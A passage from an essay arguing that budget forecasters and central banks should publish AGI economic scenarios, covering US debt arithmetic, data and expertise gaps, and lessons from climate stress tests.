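| 3.5% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 4.5% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

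Bessent's 3 per cent growth is enough only if the government pays 2.6 per cent interest on its debt. It currently pays about 3.5 per cent on average, which gives a result close to Penn Wharton's. Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 per cent, nearer to the cost of new borrowing. An AI boom that raised growth to 3 per cent would probably raise interest rates too, making the target harder to reach. Bessent could still be right if the primary deficit also shrank, but that would take tax rises, spending cuts, or more restraint than Congress usually shows when revenue is growing.

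Optimism about AI has also entered the debate on monetary policy. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) describes an AI productivity boost as "a linchpin of administration demands for lower interest rates". In August 2025, a columnist in The Irish Times cited a CBO projection in which debt in 2055 is 113 per cent of GDP instead of 156. CBO had only raised productivity growth by half a percentage point, but the column presented the result as an effect of AI.

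All three examples occurred when no official AGI scenario existed. Not publishing one evidently doesn't stop people from using the optimistic case, and it leaves officials without a prepared answer. Swagel warned about the dangers of doing arithmetic on the fly, then had to work out his reply on stage. A published set of scenarios would have let him point to one in which growth was high and the debt still rose.

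The most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues ends with lower debt than CBO's baseline, and a politician could quote that as proof that mass job losses are good for the budget. Elmendorf said the improvement appears only if the government does nothing to help the people affected, which he neither expects nor recommends. An office publishing such a scenario could make this condition clearer by printing the cost of a basic level of support next to every debt figure.

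### Data and expertise

Official statistics don't show how many people have lost their jobs to AI. Two US senators, the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, have proposed a bill requiring companies to report AI-related layoffs. The bill went to a Senate committee in November and was still there the following July. Elmendorf favours collecting more data but doubts that anyone can reliably separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons. He is probably right about individual cases, since a company that buys an AI system may also be losing customers. A budget projection, though, would need only total employment and pay by occupation.

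A lack of expertise is harder to fix. In the foreword to its July report, the OBR thanks analysts from fourteen outside organisations, including institutes that specialise in health, social care, defence and tax. None of the fourteen specialises in AI. The OBR cites research on the economics of AI, but economists can't judge from that research whether AI will be able to do most office work in three years or in thirty.

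But a forecaster can rely on outside experts to answer that question. The OBR has no demographers, so it takes its population projections from the Office for National Statistics. It bases the cost of reaching net zero emissions on a path from the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on climate policy. For AI, it could start with the Government Office for Science's five scenarios and add the missing numbers on wages, profits and unemployment. Officials would then debate the economics and leave the technology to people who follow it full time.

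### The climate precedent

Central banks heard many of the same objections when they began to work on climate change. In September 2015, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that the worst damage would come long after the few years central bankers normally plan for, and that once climate change affected financial stability, it might be too late to act. Two years later, eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System, which published a shared set of scenarios in June 2020. Climate and energy researchers supplied the paths for emissions and temperature, so a central bank with no climate scientists could use the scenarios. In 2021, the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses in three thirty-year scenarios, and published the results in May 2022.

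Getting from a governor's speech to a set of results therefore took almost seven years. Counting from Korinek's December 2023 article, the same pace would put the first results for AGI in the second half of 2030, well over a year after AGI arrives in his fastest scenario.

Climate stress tests mainly helped banks prepare. In its 2022 test, the European Central Bank found that about 60 per cent of participating banks had no framework for testing climate risk, and supervisors could then press them to build one. The Bank of England did not use its own climate exercise to set capital requirements.

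For public finances, the closest parallel is fuel duty. The OBR has estimated that moving to net zero would cost the UK government around 20 per cent of GDP over fifty years, mostly because drivers of electric cars don't buy petrol. In its latest projections, taxes linked to emissions raise 1.6 per cent of GDP at the start of the 2030s but only 0.5 per cent by 2075-76. The government has since adopted a new duty on electric vehicles, which offsets about a quarter of the loss from fuel duty. The OBR's figures made the loss visible while there was still time to design a replacement, though the government might have acted without them. The loss in the OBR's AI case is more than three times as large, and no replacement is planned.

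Critics attacked the climate scenarios both for understating losses and for taking central banks beyond their mandates. In 2023 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter argued that many of the scenarios produced implausibly small losses from extreme warming, partly because the models ignored tipping points. AI scenarios could easily have the same problem if a central bank fed AGI into a model like the OBR's and reported that wages would rise. The Federal Reserve left the network in January 2025, saying the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal responsibilities. AI scenarios are less open to the complaint about mandates as long as they stick to inflation, employment and bank losses.

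Using the same scenarios also exposed institutions to the same mistakes. The network based its later estimates of climate damage on a study in *Nature*, which the journal retracted in December 2025 after other researchers found problems in the data. Central banks that adopt a common set of AI scenarios should commission at least one rival set.

Some of what made the climate work possible doesn't exist for AI. Climate scientists can measure emissions in tonnes and estimate the warming that will follow, but there is no comparable unit for AI capability and no accepted formula for estimating how many jobs will be lost as models improve. Britain's legal commitment to reach net zero by 2050 also gives the OBR an official path to model, whereas no law sets a comparable target for AI use in the economy.

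A finance minister who takes climate scenarios too seriously will probably end up too cautious, because climate damage is mostly a cost. But AI could make a country much richer, so a minister who takes the wrong AI scenario too seriously may borrow against income that never arrives.

Speed is the most important difference. A bank that expects losses in 2050 can let its existing loans expire and change its lending gradually, so the Bank of England could reasonably leave capital requirements alone. Many of the mortgages banks grant this year will run into the 2040s, but in the faster AI scenarios the borrowers could lose their jobs before 2030. If a serious AI test showed that a bank would fail, the supervisor would have to decide quite soon whether to make it hold more capital.
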